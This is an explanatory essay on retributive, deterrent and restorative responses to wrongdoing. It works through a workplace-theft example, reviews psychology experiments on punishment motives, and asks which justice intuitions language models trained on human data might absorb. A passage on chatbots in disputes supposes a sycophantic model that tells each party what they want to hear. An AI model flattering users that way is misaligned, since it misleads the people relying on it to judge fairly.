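# Which Justice Intuitions Should an AI System Learn When Judging Wrongdoing?

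## What does it mean to respond to wrongdoing retributively or restoratively?

Justice intuitions are the judgments people reach, often before they can give reasons for them, about who is at fault for a wrong and what should happen next. Much of the writing about them concerns two kinds of response. A retributive response punishes wrongdoers because they deserve it, in proportion to the wrong. A restorative response aims to repair the harm and the relationship, usually with the wrongdoer, the victim and the community taking part. Philosophers, criminologists and psychologists developed these ideas mainly with crime and courts in mind, but the ideas now also apply to artificial intelligence because people ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to judge quarrels and misdeeds. The models' answers depend on the human writing and human ratings used to train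 them.

### One theft, several responses

Suppose a cashier takes 400 pounds from a co-worker's locker, and the manager suspends the cashier for two weeks without pay because the manager thinks the theft merits it. This response is retributive because it is based on desert, which is what a person merits for what they did, regardless of the consequences of giving it to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) sets out three principles. People who commit certain wrongs, serious crimes above all, deserve to suffer a proportionate punishment. It is good in itself for a legitimate punisher to give them that punishment. It is wrong to punish the innocent intentionally or the guilty disproportionately. Desert therefore both justifies the penalty and limits it. A retributive manager would see some reason to penalize the cashier even if the cashier were about to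 retire, but would object to a penalty fit for someone who had emptied the safe.

Another manager sacks the cashier and tells the whole staff why, to discourage anyone else who is tempted to steal from the lockers. The aim is deterrence, preventing future wrongs by making people expect a penalty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* separates general deterrence, which works on everybody else, from specific deterrence, which works on the offender. On this reasoning, the right penalty is the mildest one that deters, and its severity depends partly on facts that have little to do with this cashier, such as how tempted the other staff are. The same encyclopedia summarizes the criminological evidence as showing that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the penalty, so a camera in the corridor might deter more theft than the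 sacking.

Or the manager could ban the cashier from handling cash. The purpose would be incapacitation, which means making a wrong hard or impossible to repeat. It does not depend on fear or a change of heart, and it should last only as long as the risk does. Whether a ban makes sense depends on the wrong it is meant to prevent, since keeping the cashier off the tills would not prevent theft from the lockers. Penalties can also aim at reform, in the hope that the cashier comes to see stealing differently rather than just dreading the next suspension.

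None of this gets the co-worker's money back. Compensation means making up for the victim's loss, whether or not the wrongdoer suffers. The co-worker would be equally compensated whether the cashier repaid the 400 pounds out of wages or the shop's insurer paid it.

A restorative response involves more than repaying the money. The United Nations' *Basic principles on the use of restorative justice programmes in criminal matters* (ECOSOC, 2002) defines a restorative process as one in which the victim and offender, with others affected where appropriate, actively work together to resolve matters arising from the crime, generally with a facilitator's help. Both must consent freely, and either may withdraw at any time. They should normally agree on the basic facts first, and any agreement they reach should impose only reasonable and proportionate obligations. In the shop, the cashier and co-worker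 might meet for an hour in the back office with a neutral facilitator. The co-worker explains that the 400 pounds was for the rent. The cashier apologises and offers to repay 50 pounds a week, and they agree on what to tell the rest of the staff.

McCarty's *Restorative Justice*, a theological account of the movement, describes meetings like this in a case from 1974. Two drunk teenagers in Elmira, Ontario, damaged twenty-two properties, slashing tyres and breaking windows. A judge who was tired of seeing the same people in his courtroom worked with local Mennonites on an alternative. The boys went door to door to hear what they had done to people, apologise, and find out what repair would take. The repair amounted to paying for the damage that insurance did not cover.

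Finally, the co-worker might forgive the cashier. Forgiveness means giving up resentment, or a claim to penalise, while still holding that a wrong was done. Philosophers disagree about whether the core of forgiveness is a change in the victim's feelings, in how the victim treats the offender, or in what the two owe each other.

### Wrongness, blame and what to do

All these responses concern what should be done about a wrong. Two other questions come first, whether the act was wrong and how much the person is to blame. Blame is the judgment that a person is at fault for a wrong, which is separate from the decision about what should be done to them. The co-worker can blame the cashier completely and still want nothing done. A strict manager can dock an employee's pay when the till is short through an honest mistake, while hardly blaming the employee.

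Researchers have often treated these questions as one. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, collected the measures that psychologists had called "moral judgment". Participants were variously asked how bad an act was, whether it was forbidden, whether it was wrong, and how much blame the agent deserved. People do not use these words interchangeably. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large body of American English, Malle found only one that referred to arguably unintentional behaviour.

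Experiments also show that people judge wrongness and punishment differently. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, compared how much people's judgments depend on what an agent wanted and believed with how much they depend on what the agent caused. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review that work and later studies. Judgments of wrongness depended mainly on whether the agent wanted and expected harm, whether or not harm occurred. The outcome mattered much more for judgments of blame and punishment. Most people would therefore judge that a cashier who forces the locker and finds it empty has done something just as wrong as the one who finds 400 pounds, but should get a lighter penalty.

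Researchers still dispute why outcomes matter. People may see a bad result and infer that the agent must have been careless. Kupfer and colleagues cite a study by Kneer and Machery that found this effect. It also found that people chose stiffer penalties for worse outcomes even when the researchers controlled for how negligent the agent seemed. Children show a similar gap. By four or five they are less inclined to call an accident naughty, but their views on punishment follow the outcome until about seven. A test that asks a person or a language model one question and treats the answer as their moral judgment may therefore miss most of this.

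### Retribution and revenge, compensation and restoration, forgiveness and excuse

The philosopher Robert Nozick drew five distinctions between retribution and revenge, although the usual complaint about retribution is that it is a form of revenge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy highlights two of them. Revenge is personal, and it involves pleasure in another's suffering, while retribution need not involve emotion, or may involve only satisfaction that justice was done. Slashing the cashier's tyres would be revenge by the co-worker, but there may be a retributive reason for the suspension even if the co-worker doesn't want anyone to suffer.

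The distinction shows up in surveys, but researchers don't label it consistently. Gerber and Jackson (2013), in *Retribution as Revenge and Retribution as Just Deserts*, surveyed 176 people online and found two separate attitudes. People who endorsed revenge were more likely to support harsh punishment and denying offenders fair procedures. Endorsing just deserts was associated with support for fair procedures, once the researchers had controlled for revenge. However, Gerber and Jackson define just deserts as restoring justice through proportional compensation from the offender, which combines desert with compensation, while the cashier's case keeps the two separate. They also describe an earlier study of Dutch judges that used the label "just desert" for the cluster of attitudes they call revenge. It is therefore safer to interpret such findings by the questions people answered than by the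 name of the scale.

Compensation and restoration are easy to confuse because restorative agreements often include repayment. They differ in how the repayment comes about and what it is for. Wenzel, Okimoto and colleagues describe retributive justice as punishment that one side imposes, and restorative justice as a process in which both sides reaffirm the values they share. By that standard, a manager who just deducts 400 pounds from the cashier's wages has compensated the co-worker but restored nothing between the two, who still have to work together.

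The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Forgiveness* distinguishes forgiving from excusing, justifying, pardoning and reconciling. Excusing the cashier means deciding that the theft was not really the cashier's fault, perhaps because someone had made threats, while justifying the theft means deciding that it was not wrong. Most philosophers hold that forgiving is incompatible with either, since the person who forgives still thinks that the other did wrong and had no good excuse. The manager can pardon the cashier by waiving the suspension, but on a common view only the victim can forgive, so the manager cannot forgive the cashier on the co-worker's behalf. Forgiving also does not require reconciliation, so the co-worker can forgive the cashier and still ask for different shifts.

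### Why "retributive or restorative" is not a single scale

In practice, people freely mix retributive and restorative responses to wrongdoing, so it is hard to place a person or an AI system on a single scale from harsh to gentle. The criminologist Kathleen Daly sat in on restorative conferences where people censured the offence, asked how to keep the offender out of trouble, and worked out how to make it up to the victim. In *Restorative versus Retributive Justice*, she describes the contrast between the two kinds of justice as a simplification that advocates use to promote the restorative kind. She thinks each depends on the other. Censure should ideally come first, because an apology or a repayment means little until everyone has acknowledged the wrong, and offenders may experience both the censure and the repair as punishment, whatever the organisers intend.

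Ordinary people also seem to want the response to a crime to serve several goals at once. In *Punishment and Beyond*, Gromet and Darley (2009) gave 43 Princeton undergraduates eight crimes that varied in severity, threat to society and whether the victim was one person or the community. For each crime, the students rated five goals as essential, desirable or unnecessary, without having to rank them. The goals were punishing the offender, rehabilitating the offender, restoring the victim, restoring the community and reinforcing its values. Punishment mattered to the students, but they considered other goals equally necessary.

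The participants were a small group of students, most of them politically liberal, and the instructions to consider the offender, victim and community may have suggested repair to them. Gromet and Darley report a similar pattern in a later study that omitted the instruction that worried them most, the one about victims. In that study, people's choice of sanctions also depended on whether they were focusing on the offender, the victim or the community. Without prompting, they tended to focus on punishing the offender, so although people do want repair, they may need a prompt to consider it.

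A manager could therefore reasonably suspend the cashier briefly, require repayment, move them off the tills for a while and arrange a meeting. Punishment and repair can still conflict. A sacked cashier has no wages to repay from, and an apology made to shorten a suspension means less to its recipient. But these conflicts are practical and depend on the case. When a questionnaire makes people choose between punishing and repairing, their answers show which they put first, but not that they reject the other.

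### How a language model comes to have a view

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it calculates how likely each possible next word or fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, the first stage of making a model, developers run the program over a very large collection of writing and keep adjusting its internal numbers to improve its predictions. That writing is likely to include court judgments, sermons, crime novels and forum threads about flatmates who steal. The resulting model can continue a sentence the way a judge who favors harsh punishment would, or the way a mediator would, depending on how the sentence starts.

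Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example answers, typically by pairing questions with the kind of reply they want. If the examples about workplace theft mostly suggest starting with a calm conversation, the model will tend to suggest that too, including in cases that no example covered.

In preference optimisation, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use the records of these choices, called preference data, to train the model to give answers like those the raters preferred. They can do this directly or first train a reward model, a second model that learns from the preference data to score each answer. Suppose one answer tells the manager to dismiss the cashier, the other proposes repayment and an apology, and the rater picks the second. Because the preference data include only the choice, developers can't tell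 from them whether the rater believes in second chances or just thought the second answer was better written.

A model can make general statements about justice and decide particular cases, but its statements and decisions may not agree. Malle notes that, in people, asking what someone would do in a moral dilemma produces different patterns of results from asking what is permissible. A model might argue sensibly for repair, then choose a long suspension when given the cashier's file and asked for a number of days. Only experiments that ask for both a general statement and a decision can show whether it does this.

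The decisions matter more once people act on them. Many people already take personal conflicts to chatbots, and the person typing is usually a party to the dispute. A sycophantic model, one that tends to side with or flatter the person it is talking to, could recommend dismissal to the co-worker who describes a betrayal and understanding to the cashier who describes a desperate week. A manager might paste in the incident notes and ask for a draft disciplinary letter, and whatever penalty the draft proposes becomes the starting point. Researchers have also tested models as sentencers using vignettes, short written cases that they vary one detail at a time to see which details change the judgment. In these tests, the model has to choose a specific penalty, such as a number of years in prison.

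## Do people punish to give wrongdoers what they deserve or to prevent harm?

Asking people why they punish is a poor way to learn their motives. When a survey lists several justifications, people tend to agree with all of them, and they may not know which one guided a particular decision. The penalty alone doesn't show the motive either. A manager may suspend a thief for two weeks because she thinks the thief deserves it or because of the effect on other staff. Psychologists have therefore studied how penalties change with the facts of a case.

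### Working back from sentences to motives

Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson, in *Why Do We Punish?* (2002), used policy capturing, a method in which researchers give people vignettes and infer from their decisions which details they relied on. To separate desert from deterrence, Carlsmith and colleagues needed facts that should matter to someone with one aim but not to someone with the other.

For desert, they chose the seriousness of the offence and the offender's motive. Someone who embezzles to fund a lavish life seems to deserve more punishment than someone who gives the money to badly paid workers. For deterrence, the chance of getting caught is key, because a rational thief discounts the penalty by the chance of escaping it. If half of all locker thieves get caught, a two-week suspension averages out to one week per thief. If only one in ten gets caught, the suspension has to last ten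 weeks to produce the same average. Publicity also matters, since a penalty that nobody hears about can't discourage anybody else.

The researchers first checked that ordinary people see these connections. They gave 117 Princeton students short descriptions of the two theories and asked them which theory, if either, each of nine facts belonged to. On average, the students sorted 72% of the key facts as intended. They did worst on the chance of detection, which 68% assigned to deterrence.

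### Embezzlers and polluters

In the first of the three main studies, 336 Princeton students each read one case and recommended a punishment. Some read about a clerk who skims $5,600 from a shop over eight months. Others read about the owner of a dry-cleaning chain who dumps toxic chemicals in fields to save money, knowing that they may seep into drinking water. In another version, only the motive for the crime differed: an executive embezzled either to help underpaid factory workers overseas or to cover gambling debts. The researchers also varied how easy the crime was to detect or, in one version, how much publicity the sentence would get.

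The students recommended harsher punishment in the more blameworthy cases. On a seven-point scale of severity, their average recommendation rose from 4.1 (several months in jail) to 5.4 (slightly more than a year). This difference in desert accounted for 26% of the variation in their answers. The deterrence facts had no detectable effect. When deterrence required a heavier penalty, the average rose only from 4.09 to 4.17 in the less blameworthy cases and from 5.34 to 5.46 in the more blameworthy ones.

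The second study, with 329 students, tested whether students had failed to notice the information about detection, and it used stronger contrasts. The worst offender now dumped toxic waste for profit, while the mildest embezzled to help the poor. The students did notice the deterrence facts, rating the hard-to-detect crimes 5.6 out of 7 for difficulty of detection and the easy ones 2.8, but they still ignored these facts when they chose a punishment. Desert moved their recommendations from 2.9 to 5.0, or from three or four weeks in jail to a year, and accounted for 39% of the variation. Moral outrage explained part of this effect. The students were angrier about crimes that were more serious and less excusable, and the angrier they were, the more severely they punished.

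The third study, with 351 students, let participants pursue deterrence without using a prison sentence. A company had discovered an embezzlement but didn't yet know who was responsible, and the students decided how much effort it should put into catching the culprit and into preventing similar crimes. They assigned more effort to prevention (5.5 out of 7) than to catching the culprit (4.2), but they didn't assign more effort to prevention when the crime was hard to detect. They assigned slightly more effort to prevention when the embezzler was a gambler rather than a benefactor, which makes little sense as a way to prevent crime. Once the company had caught the embezzler, the students' sentences again depended on motive, which accounted for 15% of the variation, and not on how hard the crime was to detect.

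All participants were students at one elite university, and all the crimes were deliberate. Carlsmith and colleagues argue that highly educated people should be more likely than others to follow the logic of deterrence, but this is a guess about how other people would respond. The students also couldn't choose repair instead of a penalty, so we can't tell from their sentences whether they would have preferred it.

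### Offenders who might do it again

A person who cares little about deterring others might still want to lock up a dangerous offender to prevent more crimes. Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000) tested for this motive in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*. They gave 54 university students ten criminal cases that varied in moral seriousness and in how likely the offender was to commit similar crimes again. The students gave longer sentences for more serious offences, but the risk of reoffending made no difference.

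Darley and colleagues found one exception in a second study, in which 83 undergraduates considered an offender whose violence came from a brain tumour. Participants wanted to lock the offender up to prevent further harm rather than to give a deserved punishment. So people can think about incapacitation, and they seem to turn to it when an offender is hard to blame and desert therefore gives them little guidance. That conclusion relies heavily on one unusual case, but it is consistent with how courts detain some people who are not responsible for what they did, usually because they are dangerous.

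### What people say and what they choose

Participants in the third embezzlement study said they supported both philosophies, rating desert 5.4 out of 7 and deterrence 4.7. Carlsmith and colleagues describe this as strong support for deterrence. Yet that support had little effect on the sentences. People who favoured deterrence over desert responded only slightly more than others to the chance of detection.

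Earlier research on the death penalty found something similar. Supporters most often said that executions deter murder, but they kept supporting the penalty when researchers showed them evidence that executions don't.

*On Justifying Punishment* (Carlsmith, 2008) used nationally representative samples rather than students. In the first study, 133 people punished in line with retribution, and the reasons they gave did not correlate with how they had punished. In the second, 125 people rated laws based on deterrence as fair in the abstract, but often rejected the results once the laws were applied. Two school drug policies from the study materials show how this can happen. One expels every pupil who breaks the rules, whatever the drug or quantity, to send a clear message. The other fits the response to the offence. A parent might well support the first policy but object when the school expels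 a child for owning a marijuana pipe.

Carlsmith and colleagues suggested an explanation in 2002 but did not test it. People considering a type of crime, such as insider trading, think about society and how to reduce the crime, but when they sentence a particular inside trader, they think about what that person did. On this account, people who praise deterrence are answering a different question from the one they face as jurors, so they are neither lying nor confused.

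This affects anyone who uses human judgments to train a language model. In essays and survey answers about why society punishes, people would often mention deterrence, but the punishments they chose would mostly reflect the seriousness of the crime and the offender's motive. A developer who collected only one kind of data would get a lopsided picture of what people think.

### Paying for punishment that nobody will notice

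*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) reports an experiment in which people had to pay to punish, unlike in a questionnaire, and some of the punishments could not deter. In Zurich, 111 men played 54 short games for real money, each with different strangers. In each game, the player and a bystander could each entrust five Swiss francs to a third person, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee chose whether to return none of it, a quarter or half to one of the two. A computer decided what the other got back. The player then received another five francs and could spend some or all of it to reduce the trustee's earnings by two francs for each franc spent.

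In the open games, the trustee received a written message about any punishment, while in the hidden games the trustee never found out. Trustees didn't know how much money they had received in total or how much the computer had returned, so they couldn't detect a punishment from their final payment. The players knew this and had to pass a quiz on it before starting. A hidden punishment therefore took money from the trustee but couldn't teach the trustee a lesson.

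Players punished selfish trustees more than fair ones even when the punishment was hidden. When the players themselves were the victims, the effect size was 0.61 for whether they punished and 0.74 for how much they spent (0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large). They also paid to punish when someone else was the victim, which is called third-party punishment. Those effects were smaller, at 0.56 for whether they punished and 0.47 for how much they spent, and the latter fell just short of statistical significance.

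Players might have punished only because they disliked seeing someone else end up richer. To test this, Crockett and colleagues included games in which the computer made all of the trustee's decisions. Players punished less in these games than when a trustee had chosen to return nothing, so envy or a preference for equality can't be the whole explanation.

Afterwards, the players rated their own motives on a five-point scale, giving deterrence an average of 3.06 and retribution only 1.75. Players who rated deterrence higher tended to spend more when the trustee would find out (a correlation of 0.42), but ratings for retribution were unrelated to behaviour (0.02). Players may not have recognised a retributive motive in themselves, or may not have wanted to admit to it, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, someone's denial of a retributive motive is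 weak evidence that they lack one.

It is less clear that the motive was desert. Crockett and colleagues define retribution as wanting the norm violator to suffer, which could just as well be revenge when the punisher is also the victim. The third-party games give better evidence of desert because the observer had no personal injury to avenge. Retribution was weaker in those games but still present.

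### The message objection

In most of the earlier experiments that seemed to show retribution, the wrongdoer could be expected to know about the penalty, so people might have been punishing to express disapproval or to point out that a rule exists. Nadelhoffer, Heshmati and colleagues raised this objection in *Folk Retributivism and the Communication Confound* and tested it in three online studies, with 74, 41 and 180 people in the United States. In the last study, which used real money, one player could destroy some of another's tokens, and a third player could then take tokens away from the first. Some third players learned that the first player would notice the loss, and others learned that the first player didn't know about the tokens and would never miss them. The third players were no less likely to punish when the first player would never find out.

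Crockett and colleagues, by contrast, found that people punished more when the target would know about it. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Nadelhoffer and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate difference. They split their 180 people across five conditions, only two of which involved deciding whether to punish the wrongdoer. Crockett and colleagues' players in Zurich each made dozens of decisions in both kinds of game, which makes a difference easier to find. Both experiments undermine the claim that people punish only to send a message, but the Zurich experiment suggests that many people also want to send one.

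*Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* treats the extra punishment in the open games as a sign that punishers care about consequences. Crockett and colleagues allow for that, but also for the possibility that players wanted the trustee to feel bad as well as lose money. If so, some of the apparent deterrence was retribution too.

Sarin, Ho and colleagues, in *Punishment*, found that people expect a punishment that communicates but costs the offender nothing to be as effective as one that imposes a cost. If a stern word would work as well as a fine, deterrence alone gives little reason to take the offender's money.

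### Drunk drivers and failed poisoners

What an offender deserves depends on at least two things, as the case of the empty locker suggested. One is what the person had in mind, and the other is what happened. Cushman begins with two drivers whose states of mind were alike but whose actions had different results. Hal and Peter drink beer at the same bar, drive home drunk and lose control on icy roads. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts at the time, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter two and a half to fifteen years in prison. Most people feel that the two men behaved equally badly, yet they would find it absurd to fine Peter only $250 or to imprison Hal for years.

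To measure the two parts separately, Cushman wrote stories such as one in which Jenny welds a piece of metal while her partner holds it. Each story specifies whether Jenny thinks the heat will burn her partner, whether she wants it to, and whether it does. Separate groups of 160 people judged how wrong the behaviour was, how much blame the person deserved, or how much punishment they deserved. The table shows what share of the variation in average answers each fact explained.

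| Question | Expecting harm | Wanting harm | Harm occurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Even for blame and punishment, what Jenny expected and wanted together mattered more than the outcome. *The Importance of Unfair Intentions and Outcome Inequality for Punishment* (Hechler and Kessler, 2022) varied intention and outcome separately and found a similar mixture. Victims and observers both punished bad intentions and unequal outcomes, though victims punished more harshly. Intention counts for less in some societies.

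In Cushman's last experiment, people were more likely to spare an attempted murderer prison if his intended victim died by coincidence. Brown, a runner, wants to kill a rival named Smith and sprinkles poppy seeds on his salad, wrongly believing that Smith is allergic to them. In one version, Smith is unharmed. In the other, he dies because the salad happens to contain hazelnuts, to which he is allergic. Brown's actions and intentions are the same in both versions, but 34.5% of the first sample gave him no prison time when Smith died, compared with 19.5% when Smith was unharmed. In a second sample, the figures were 45% and 16%.

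To explain this, Cushman proposes that people make two separate assessments. In one they start from the harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other they start from the act and consider what the person was thinking. When Smith dies, some people identify the hazelnuts as the cause and don't go on to consider what Brown was trying to do. People who did give Brown a sentence gave about the same one in both versions. Cushman cautions that this finding comes from a single pair of stories and needs repeating with others.

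Neither standard theory of punishment easily explains these judgments. If desert depends on what Kant called "internal wickedness", Hal and Peter deserve the same punishment, and Brown deserves the same punishment in both stories. Deterrence doesn't explain much either, because Hal and Peter made the same decision when they left the bar, which is when a threat would have had to influence them. Ordinary retribution is backward-looking, like the philosophical version, but it gives more weight to luck than many philosophers would accept.

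### Is retribution just a first reaction?

In 2008, Carlsmith and Darley proposed a dual-process model to explain why retribution dominates. In this model, fast, automatic thinking produces a retributive reaction to a crime. Slower, deliberate thinking can override that reaction and bring in deterrence or public safety, but it rarely does. If they are right, people who stop to think should care less about what wrongdoers deserve.

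Some evidence seemed to support the view that people punish retributively by intuition and consider consequences when they deliberate. People punish more harshly when another task distracts them, and less harshly when told to think carefully. But Rehren and Zisman (2022), in *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model*, point out that these studies measured how severely people punished, not why. Someone judging hastily might be harsh because they think the wrongdoer deserves it, or because they crudely assume that harshness deters.

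Their own preregistered study, with predictions recorded before data collection, examined which information people wanted when deciding on a punishment. Participants in the United Kingdom had to punish an offender and could request facts about the case one at a time. Some facts concerned desert, such as the offender's intent, while others concerned deterrence, such as how common the crime was, or the risk of reoffending. The first request added five points to the score for its motive, the second added four, and so on down to one, for a total of fifteen. About half of the participants were told to think carefully before each request.

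Without that instruction, desert scored 9.18 points, incapacitation 5.57 and deterrence 0.25. With it, the scores were 8.86, 5.88 and 0.26, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The study confirmed that people put desert first, but found no evidence that reflection changes this.

The test was fairly weak. The instruction added only about four seconds to each request, and Rehren and Zisman excluded 218 people who failed an attention check, leaving 342. They also found no sign that people who took longer asked for different facts. The dual-process model may still be right, but it is not enough reason to treat retributive judgments as mere reflexes.

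People also asked fairly often about the risk of reoffending, which bears on incapacitation, although that risk had not affected sentences in the 2000 study. People can want to know a fact without letting it change the sentence they give, and the two studies used different people and cases.

### Could people be trying to deter and doing it badly?

The most difficult objection to the vignette studies is that people may want to deter crime but have poor ideas about how to do it. An economist knows that a crime that is hard to detect needs a heavier penalty to deter it. But someone who just thinks "serious crimes need serious penalties, or everyone will commit them" would choose the same sentences as a retributivist.

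Goodwin and Benforado (2014), in *Judging the Goring Ox*, argue that retribution and general deterrence are hard to separate when the offenders are human. The main difficulty is that a more serious crime calls for more punishment under both theories, since a society also has more reason to prevent poisoned wells than petty theft. Carlsmith (2008) had anticipated this doubt and answered that a believer in deterrence need not worry about punishing minor crimes too heavily, because a frightening enough threat would prevent them and nobody would suffer the penalty. This reply is weak because threats sometimes fail, and if theft and murder carry the same penalty, a thief has less reason to leave witnesses alive.

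One part of the 2002 research supports the critics. In the second study, 96 students sentenced the offender again, once based on desert and once based on deterrence. The deterrence instructions explained that penalties should rise when detection is unlikely. The students raised the penalty from 3.8 to 4.8 whether or not detection was likely. Since people ignored the chance of detection even when they were trying to deter, the fact that they ignored it the first time doesn't prove they had another aim.

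Carlsmith and colleagues emphasise instead that when the students sentenced on the basis of desert, their average was 3.7, almost identical to their original answer, so desert was probably what they had been using all along. This is reasonable evidence, though people who have just given an answer also have some reason to stick to it. In another test, 138 students sentenced someone for dumping toxic waste and then learned whether the crime now did more harm than it had ten years earlier or just as much, and whether it was becoming more common or holding steady. Greater harm led 21% more of them to raise the sentence, while a rising crime rate led only 5% more to do so, which could easily be chance. A spreading crime might need more deterrence, but the students may have thought it unfair to punish one offender for what other people were doing.

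Hidden punishment is harder for the critics to explain. The Zurich players could see without any theory of deterrence that a trustee who never finds out about a penalty can't learn from it, and they had passed a quiz on that point. A critic can still say that they were acting out of habit, since punishment outside the laboratory usually gets noticed. Krasnow et al. (2016) similarly propose that third-party punishment comes from a psychology for deterring threats to one's own interests. Even if they are right about its purpose, what people feel could still be a simple wish to see wrongdoers punished.

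Goodwin and Benforado asked people about animals that had attacked humans, since killing one animal doesn't deter others. The greater the loss an attack caused, the more people thought the animal deserved to die. They also thought the culprit deserved death more than an almost identical animal of the same species that had done nothing. Killing the culprit prevents it from attacking again, which may explain the second finding, but not why a greater loss made the animal seem more deserving of death.

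## When do people prefer repair or forgiveness to punishment?

An experiment that only lets people punish or do nothing can't show whether they would rather repair the harm. The players in Zurich who paid for hidden punishments could take money from a selfish trustee or keep their own, but they couldn't give any to the person who had been cheated. The Princeton students who sentenced embezzlers couldn't order repayment either, so the researchers would have recorded a wish to see the victim repaid as a wish to punish. A test that makes a language model answer in years of prison also can't show whether the model would recommend repair instead.

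### Getting the money back

Heffner and FeldmanHall (2019), in *Why we don't always punish*, added an option to respond without punishing. They used the Justice Game, in which one player proposes how to split a dollar and the other responds. In the first experiment, 150 people recruited online played the responder. A computer secretly made the offers, the worst of which gave the proposer 90 cents and the participant 10.

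After a 90–10 offer, participants chose between two outcomes. One punished the proposer by reversing the split, so the proposer got 10 cents and the participant 90. The other let the proposer keep 90 cents and compensated the participant with a set payment between 10 and 90 cents. When compensation was low, most people reversed the split, which also paid them more. When they could get the full 90 cents without reducing the proposer's payment, the share who punished was almost 50 percentage points lower, and most people chose compensation.

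That drop could mean that people had been punishing for the money. Another set of choices removed this incentive by giving participants 90 cents whatever they did, so they decided only whether the proposer should lose money too. They usually left the proposer alone, and the size of the possible penalty, whether 10 cents or 80, made no detectable difference. The same people also made these choices on behalf of other victims, with similar results. Earlier experiments with the Justice Game had found the same preference for compensation, and raising the stake from one dollar to ten hadn't changed how people behaved.

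In the second experiment, 200 people could set both final payments, which didn't have to add up to a dollar. On average they left the proposer about 50 cents whatever the original offer, so a proposer who had tried to keep 90 cents lost about 40. People therefore did punish when they could choose freely, but as the offers became more unfair, they increased their own payment by more than they cut the proposer's. Compensation looks easier here than it usually is because the experimenters supplied the extra money, whereas in the shop example somebody has to provide the 400 pounds.

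The results differed for crimes. Heffner and FeldmanHall asked 134 people to imagine being the victim of 29 offences, ranging from disorderly conduct to murder, and to rate how much compensation they should get and how much punishment the offender should get. Both ratings rose with the severity of the crime, but the punishment rating rose faster. For a crime of average severity, it was about eight points higher than the compensation rating on a scale from −50 to 50. So people still want compensation for serious wrongs, but no longer in place of punishment.

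### Small compensation and large punishment

*Compensate a little, but punish a lot* (Galak and Chow, 2019) seems at first to contradict this. In its first experiment, 385 people watched a "decider", actually a computer program, divide $20 with someone else in each of five rounds. Some saw a fair decider who shared equally and then lost $25 by chance. Others saw a selfish decider who kept everything and then won $25 by chance. The observers could spend their own earnings to give money to the unlucky decider or take it from the lucky one.

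Across four experiments, people were eager to compensate but gave only small amounts. Few chose to punish, but those who did took a lot, apparently because they thought they had to remove the whole undeserved gain to put things right.

Differences in design explain most of the apparent conflict. Each participant in Galak and Chow's first experiment saw only one kind of injustice, so nobody had to choose between helping a victim and punishing the person who caused the harm. The gains and losses came from luck, and correcting them cost the observer money, whereas helping and punishing were both free in the Justice Game. Galak and Chow measured how much it takes to correct each kind of injustice, not which remedy people would choose for a single wrong. The two papers roughly agree on how often people choose each response, since compensation was the more common choice in both.

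### When a meeting is not enough

Neither game offered a restorative process. In *Restoration and Retribution*, Gromet and Darley (2006) asked 39 Princeton students to choose one of three procedures for each of nine crimes. The first was a conference between victim and offender that could end in an apology, repayment or community service, but not prison. The second was the same conference, after which a judge could add a prison sentence. The third was an ordinary court. The table shows how serious the students rated each crime, from 1 to 7, and the percentage who chose each procedure.

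| Crime | Seriousness | Conference only | Conference, then judge | Court only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism | 2.8 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Assault | 3.2 | 85% | 8% | 8% |
| Bike theft | 3.5 | 79% | 13% | 8% |
| Mugging | 4.0 | 44% | 36% | 21% |
| Oil drum theft | 4.4 | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Burglary | 5.2 | 15% | 61% | 23% |
| Identity theft | 5.3 | 8% | 77% | 15% |
| Attempted murder | 6.1 | 5% | 69% | 26% |
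| Rape | 6.3 | 0% | 79% | 21% |

Most students were content to leave prison out even for the assault, in which a punch in a sports bar broke a man's nose. Hardly anyone was content to do so for the four most serious crimes, but most students still kept the conference and added the judge. A survey that had offered only "conference" or "court" would have recorded many of these people as opponents of restorative justice.

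The conference also affected the sentence. In a second study, Gromet and Darley told 43 students that some conferences had failed. For the four most serious crimes, offenders who had reached an agreement with the victim got sentences well below the standard one, averaging 2.7 on the severity scale compared with 4.7 for those sent straight to court. Offenders whose conferences failed got sentences nearly as severe as those sent straight to court, about 4.5, whether they had refused to cooperate or had tried sincerely but wanted a different remedy than the victim did.

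These were small samples of psychology students, who were told that victims had rated such meetings very positively. The second group was also warier, and 42% of them sent the rape case straight to court. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the effect of the crime's seriousness, which was about equally strong in both studies.

### One sanction, several purposes

To follow up the finding that students want justice to serve several goals, Gromet and Darley (2009) asked another 61 students which of 15 sanctions could achieve each goal. Of these students, 84% said that restitution (repayment by the offender) could restore the victim, and 70% said it could punish the offender. For prison, 93% said it could punish the offender, but 67% said it could also restore the victim.

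People's motives are therefore as unclear when they choose repayment as when they choose a suspension. Someone who makes the cashier repay 400 pounds may want the co-worker to be able to pay rent, or may want the cashier to lose the money. Someone who asks for a prison sentence may believe that the victim needs it to recover.

### Threats to status and threats to shared values

The seriousness of a crime can't be the whole explanation, because people respond differently to the same offence depending on who committed it. Wenzel, Okimoto and colleagues (2009), in *Justice through consensus*, propose that a wrong can threaten two things. One is the victim's status and power, since the offender has taken advantage of the victim and treated them with contempt. Punishment counters this by lowering the offender's status and power. The other is the values that victim and offender were supposed to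 share. The offender helps reaffirm these by coming to agree that the act was wrong.

Wenzel and colleagues predicted that people would want restoration more when the offender belonged to their own group, because agreement from group members matters more to them. When a colleague steals from you, the theft raises doubts about what your group believes. If the thief is a stranger with different values, you had no reason to expect better, and the stranger's opinion of stealing does little to confirm yours.

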